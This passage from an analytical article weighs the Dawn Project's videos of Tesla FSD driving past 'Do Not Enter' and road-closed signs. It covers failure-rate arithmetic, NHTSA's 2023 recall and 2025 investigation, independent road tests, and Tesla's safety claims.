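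O'Dowd also hired the bus and chose the street. Hiring the bus is a weak reason to call the test unfair, since it was a real school bus with a working stop sign. The choice of street is a stronger reason, because the team could have looked in advance for a place where FSD fails.

Critics also object that the driver let the car continue. Birdwatch Archive (2024) contains a May 2024 note accusing the group of testing FSD "as a fully unsupervised autonomous system", against Tesla's instructions. Eskin had similarly complained of "unsafe and improper use". They are right about the instructions, but a tester who brakes before the sign never finds out whether the car would have stopped. The objection is stronger against O'Dowd's conclusions, because a test with a passive driver shows what the software does but not how often a Tesla with an attentive driver would enter a closed street.

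The group worked openly, in front of a reporter, neighbours and the AI Addict group, which makes outright fakery at Peabody improbable. O'Dowd had also planned to take journalists along in the car that day on Glen Annie Road, with a stroller and a mannequin in the way. A resident told the crew to leave, and about five sheriff's deputies escorted everyone out. This openness does not show that the choice of street was fair, because O'Dowd's team had made it before anyone arrived.

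Testing other cars on the same street would help show whether the test was fair. If they obeyed the same signs under the same conditions, it would be hard to argue that the test was impossible to pass. O'Dowd told School Transportation News that similar systems from Ford and GM performed correctly in the group's tests, but he was talking about school buses. Tesla's supporters also say both companies are Green Hills customers, so his word alone is not enough.

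### One failure out of how many?

In *The dishonesty of The Dawn Project’s anti-Tesla Super Bowl ad*, Tesla owner Josh Bernoff objected that without the number of attempts and locations, nobody can tell whether FSD fails every time or once in a thousand tries, as a human driver might. He called the ad "dishonest fearmongering" because of this omission and the unsourced "90% agree" claim.

The arithmetic supports his complaint. If FSD fails with probability p on each attempt, the chance of filming at least one failure in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of filming a failure takes 29 attempts if FSD fails one time in ten, and about 300 if it fails one time in a hundred. A crew that kept trying could therefore film a convincing failure by software that obeys the sign 99% of the time.

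The Peabody test gives a better idea of the rate, because there is a count of the attempts. If the car ignores the signs with probability p on each lap, and the laps are independent, the chance of eight failures in a row is p⁸. For a car that fails half the time, that is one in 256. Setting p⁸ equal to 0.05 gives p = 0.05^(1/8), or about 0.69. Any lower failure rate would produce eight straight failures less than 5% of the time, so we can say with 95% confidence that the rate was above about 69%. (The same calculation for three impacts in three runs at Willow Springs gives only 37%, assuming FSD was on each time.)

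This result applies to one street, one set-up and one version of FSD, so we can't use it to estimate how often FSD drives past "Do Not Enter" signs in general, especially if O'Dowd's team picked Calle Rosales because the car had failed there before.

The laps were probably not independent either. The same car passed the same signs on the same day, presumably with the same map. If it kept going because its map showed the street as open, it would do so on every lap, and the last seven laps would add almost no evidence. In the extreme case, where all eight laps count as one trial, the lower bound falls from 69% to 5%. The repetition does make a one-off glitch an unlikely explanation. But the group would have learned more about how FSD treats closures in general by driving past such signs once on each of eight different streets.

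The Dawn Project used the same design in Austin on 12 June 2025, when a Model Y passed a stopped school bus and hit a child-sized mannequin in all eight runs, according to Streetsblog USA's *Are Tesla’s First Robotaxis Safe for U.S. Roads?* (2025). Those runs also took place on a single street, and they tested a bus and a mannequin, so they cannot be combined with the eight Santa Barbara runs to get a better figure for closure signs.

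## Have others recorded the same failures?

The Dawn Project chose its own streets and decided which clips to publish, so its claim that FSD ignores road signs needs outside support. Regulators, journalists and Tesla owners have since recorded many related failures, mostly at red lights and stop signs or on the wrong side of the road. Several are similar to passing a "Do Not Enter" sign, but the support for the group's claim about closed roads is much weaker.

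### The February 2023 recall

On 16 February 2023, four days after the Super Bowl ad, NHTSA announced that Tesla was recalling 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Tesla fixed the software with an over-the-air update. NHTSA said that FSD could drive straight from a turn-only lane, go through a stop sign without stopping completely, or enter an intersection on a steady yellow light without due caution. It could also fail to adjust its speed enough when the speed limit changed.

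That list did not include "Do Not Enter" signs, "Road Closed" signs, school buses or children in the road. O'Dowd said the recall confirmed his tests. The recall supported his broader argument that FSD broke traffic laws in ways Tesla needed to fix, but it did not confirm the particular failures in his ad. Stop signs are the nearest match, but the behaviour differs. In its recall report to NHTSA, Tesla described the problem as how long the car stood still at certain stop signs, particularly when nobody else was around. Ross Gerber's car ran a stop sign at speed four months after the recall.

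The dates in Tesla's report also show that the Super Bowl ad did not cause the recall. NHTSA raised its concerns with Tesla on 25 January, and Tesla decided on the recall on 7 February, five days before the ad ran. The group's earlier ads might have put pressure on NHTSA, but nothing in Tesla's account of the recall suggests it. Tesla added that it disagreed with the agency's analysis, and that it knew of 18 warranty claims that might be related and of no injuries.

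### NHTSA's investigation of 2025

A later NHTSA investigation, PE25012, came much closer to O'Dowd's subject. The agency opened it on 7 October 2025 to cover every Tesla equipped with FSD, whether Beta or Supervised, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), the NHTSA document that opened the case, reports 58 incidents, of which 44 came from complaints, 11 from crash reports and three from the media. Fourteen were crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

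The crash reports come from Tesla itself, because carmakers must tell NHTSA about certain crashes that happen within 30 seconds of a Level 2 system being in use. NHTSA sorted most of the incidents by what the car did:

| What the car did with FSD engaged | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drove through or misread a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered opposing lanes, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road | 18 | 2 | 2 |
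| Went straight on from a turn-only lane, or turned from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Some incidents appear in more than one row, so the rows do not add up to a total.

The middle row matters most for the sign tests because it includes cars that tried to turn into a road "despite the presence of wrong-way road signs". American road crews often put up "Wrong Way" and "Do Not Enter" signs together, at the exits of one-way streets and motorway ramps, so this is probably the same failure that O'Dowd filmed, or a very similar one. The row also includes cars that crossed a double yellow line or drifted into oncoming lanes during a turn, and NHTSA did not publish how many of its 22 reports involved a sign.

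NHTSA did not mention closed roads when it opened the case. It named railroad crossings as another place where the same behaviour might occur, and said it might consider other kinds of violation if it received evidence of them, so closures could still be added to the case.

Several of the red-light incidents happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, so NHTSA thought the problem might be repeatable. The agency understood that Tesla had since taken action to address it there. A car can evidently fail repeatedly in one place for reasons related to that place. This makes the eight failures on Calle Rosales in the Peabody test more believable, but it is also a reason not to assume that FSD would have done the same on the next street.

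Some of the cars in Joppa and elsewhere stopped fully at the light before driving into the intersection. According to *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on the Chinese news portal Sina, investigators concluded from this that the fault might lie in the software's decisions rather than its cameras. NHTSA's opening document contains no such conclusion. Some drivers complained that FSD had failed to detect the light correctly or had shown the wrong colour on the display, which would suggest a fault in the cameras or in the software that interprets their images.

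The complaints are unverified, and some of their writers could know more than others. In one that NHTSA later put on its list for the case, a parent describes taking over just in time and writes that dashcam footage confirmed FSD had missed a red light and directed the car onto the wrong path. Such footage can show what the car did, but a dashcam films the road and not the car's display, so we usually have only the driver's word that FSD was on. The 11 crash reports are better evidence that it was on, because Tesla filed them and has no reason to invent cases against itself.

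The three media reports in NHTSA's list came from MotorTrend, Business Insider and Forbes, not from the Dawn Project. In December the agency added a fourth, from the website The Cool Down. It seems to cover the same comparison of Tesla and Waymo as the Business Insider article, so the two may not be independent.

### The questions to Tesla

On 3 December 2025 the agency sent Tesla a long list of questions, published as NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then it had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports, or 80 in all. (A news story reposted by FIPA, a Canadian freedom-of-information group, described this as a rise from 58 to 62. That compares all of October's incidents with December's complaints alone. Complaints rose from 44 to 62.)

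NHTSA had slightly widened its definition of the suspected defect to cover any response to "traffic signals, signs, and/or lane markings" that might break the law. It listed red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railroad crossings as examples. Driving past a "Road Closed" sign would arguably fit this wording, though NHTSA did not ask about closures.

Tesla's answers to several of NHTSA's questions could settle matters that the Dawn Project's videos leave open. For every crash, Tesla had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline had to show what the system detected, how it classified any wrong-way sign, whether this conflicted with the map, and whether the driver was steering, braking or pressing the accelerator. NHTSA also asked how FSD generally resolves conflicts between its map and its cameras. Such a conflict is one of the two possible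 explanations for the Peabody result.

NHTSA also asked Tesla how many miles were driven each month with FSD engaged. Without that figure, it is hard to judge how often FSD fails from 80 reports among almost three million cars, especially since most drivers who brake in time never write to a regulator. Even if Tesla answered fully, the public might not see the answers, because companies can ask NHTSA to keep commercial information confidential.

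NHTSA is also examining whether FSD acts so unexpectedly that even an attentive driver can't intervene in time. This is a more careful version of O'Dowd's complaint that the software needs constant correction. A driver may see a "Do Not Enter" sign in plenty of time but not know until the last second or two whether the car will turn away.

### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers were due on 19 January 2026, but a week earlier the company asked for more time. Its keyword search for traffic violations had returned many irrelevant results, and it still had 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). Tesla expected to work through the resulting incidents at ten a week, a rate at which the 80 that NHTSA already knew about would take eight weeks.

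NHTSA moved the deadline to 23 February and then, according to Electrek (2026), to 9 March. On 4 March it gave Tesla until 13 April to hand over its own tests and its list of software changes, and agreed that this material would cover only FSD (Supervised). That excludes the Beta versions shown in the Dawn Project's sign footage of 2022 and 2023, so Tesla's answers are unlikely to show what it knew at the time about how those versions handled signs. On 20 March NHTSA extended the deadline for the crash timelines to 17 April.

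At the beginning of September 2026, the case was still a preliminary evaluation, the first stage of a defect investigation, and had not led to a recall, according to Sina. NHTSA upgraded an FSD investigation to the next stage in March 2026, but that was a separate case about crashes in glare, fog and other poor visibility, according to Electrek. So the agency is investigating wrong-way driving but has not found that FSD has a defect.

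### Road tests and incidents

In 2025, Forbes documented a 90-minute drive in Los Angeles, the road test that most resembles O'Dowd's own. The Dawn Project supplied the car, a 2024 Model Y with FSD 13.2.9. According to Asianet Newsable, the car ran red lights, changed lanes erratically and failed to stop for a school bus with its sign flashing. O'Dowd counted "7 safety critical errors", including an attempt to drive the wrong way down a one-way street.

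The involvement of an outside publication makes deception harder, as the local reporter's did at Peabody. But the test was not independent, because the group provided the car and its founder announced the score. The Forbes article that NHTSA cites, published in June 2025, describes a different test drive, in a newer Model Y.

Business Insider has no such connection to the group. Its journalists took five rides in Tesla's robotaxis in Austin in July 2025 and called them impressive, with "some bumps". OECD's *Tesla Robotaxi Test Rides Require Human Intervention After AI Driving Errors*, a machine-written summary of their article, records three times when Tesla's staff had to step in. In one, the car tried to enter a one-way street in the wrong direction. The robotaxis run on FSD, though not necessarily the version owners had at the time.

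Wrong-way driving is the failure reported by the widest range of sources. O'Dowd described it in 2022, drivers complained about it to NHTSA, and a car did it during a journalist's robotaxi ride. But most of these accounts don't mention a "Do Not Enter" sign. Neither summary of the 2025 drives mentions whether one stood at the street, and a car can turn the wrong way into a street marked only by a "One Way" arrow on the far corner.

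The incident in these reports most similar to driving onto a closed road happened at a railroad crossing. On 8 March 2026, Laushi Liu posted dashcam footage of his Model 3 driving at 23 mph through barriers that had just come down at a crossing near West Covina, California. He said FSD was on. Electrek's *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ drives through railroad crossing barriers in viral video* reports that the car showed no sign of slowing for the barriers and that Liu seems to have braked at about the moment of impact. Electrek had asked him for the software version but had not yet received an answer.

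Electrek concluded that FSD had failed to detect the barriers. The footage is consistent with that, but, as with the Dawn Project's clips, it would look the same if the car had detected the barriers and driven on. It was not an isolated incident, as NBC News had earlier found more than 40 reports on social media of FSD going wrong at railroad crossings, and four of the six drivers it interviewed provided video. A barrier across the lane is a much stronger cue than a sign at the kerb, so a car that misses a barrier might well miss a sign. That is an inference, though, and a crossing that closes for two minutes is a different problem for the software from a street that is closed for a week.

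The most serious stop-sign case may not involve FSD. On 6 July 2025, at an intersection in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, a 2019 Model 3 drove past a stop sign and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field. Local news reports did not mention driver assistance. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report in which Tesla had told NHTSA that a driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged". It is not public whether that system was FSD or Autopilot, which matters because FSD, unlike basic Autopilot, is supposed to stop at stop signs.

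### Tesla's side

When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, Tesla did not immediately respond to a request for comment, TribLive reported. Tesla's general position is that it has given drivers fair warning. It told early users of FSD Beta that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". Tesla's *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), a report to investors, still says in its small print that FSD needs active supervision and does not make the car autonomous.

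These warnings rebut the claim that Tesla promised a car that never passes a "Do Not Enter" sign, but they are a weaker defence of how the company sells FSD. In 2024 NHTSA told Tesla that its public statements implied, contrary to its owner's manuals, that its cars could drive themselves, and asked it to "revisit its communications" (Krisher, *US agency says Tesla's public statements imply that its vehicles can drive*, Associated Press).

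Tesla has also worked on fixing these failures. It introduced braking for stop signs in April 2020 and the reading of speed-limit signs that August. It addressed road closures much later. In the release notes for FSD 13.2, in late 2024, Tesla announced that the car would route around closed roads once other Teslas had detected them. A year later, in the notes for 14.1, it said it had built navigation into the neural network that processes the camera images, so that the car could handle blocked roads and detours as it met them.

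This is close to what the Detroit owner Toni Ezero asked for in 2022. It also suggests that the versions O'Dowd filmed could not dependably reroute when the car detected a closure. But release notes describe what Tesla meant to add, not how well it works. The clip O'Dowd posted the following month, of version 14.2.1 at a "Do Not Enter" sign, does not test the new feature, because a car does not need to detect a closure to avoid going the wrong way down a one-way street.

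Tesla's broadest defence is its safety record. Sina reports that by May 2026 Tesla was claiming more than 10 billion miles on FSD and one major collision every 5.3 million miles, which it said was better than human drivers. Critics reply that people use driver assistance mostly on easy roads such as highways, so comparing it with all human driving is unfair. In June 2026 Senator Markey's office (2026) published a letter to NHTSA in which he called Tesla's statistics misleading and incomplete, citing a Reuters investigation.

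Even if Tesla's figure is right, it measures collisions rather than missed signs. If a car heads into a closed street until its driver brakes, or drives the length of an empty one-way street in the wrong direction, Tesla's statistics would count those as miles without a collision.
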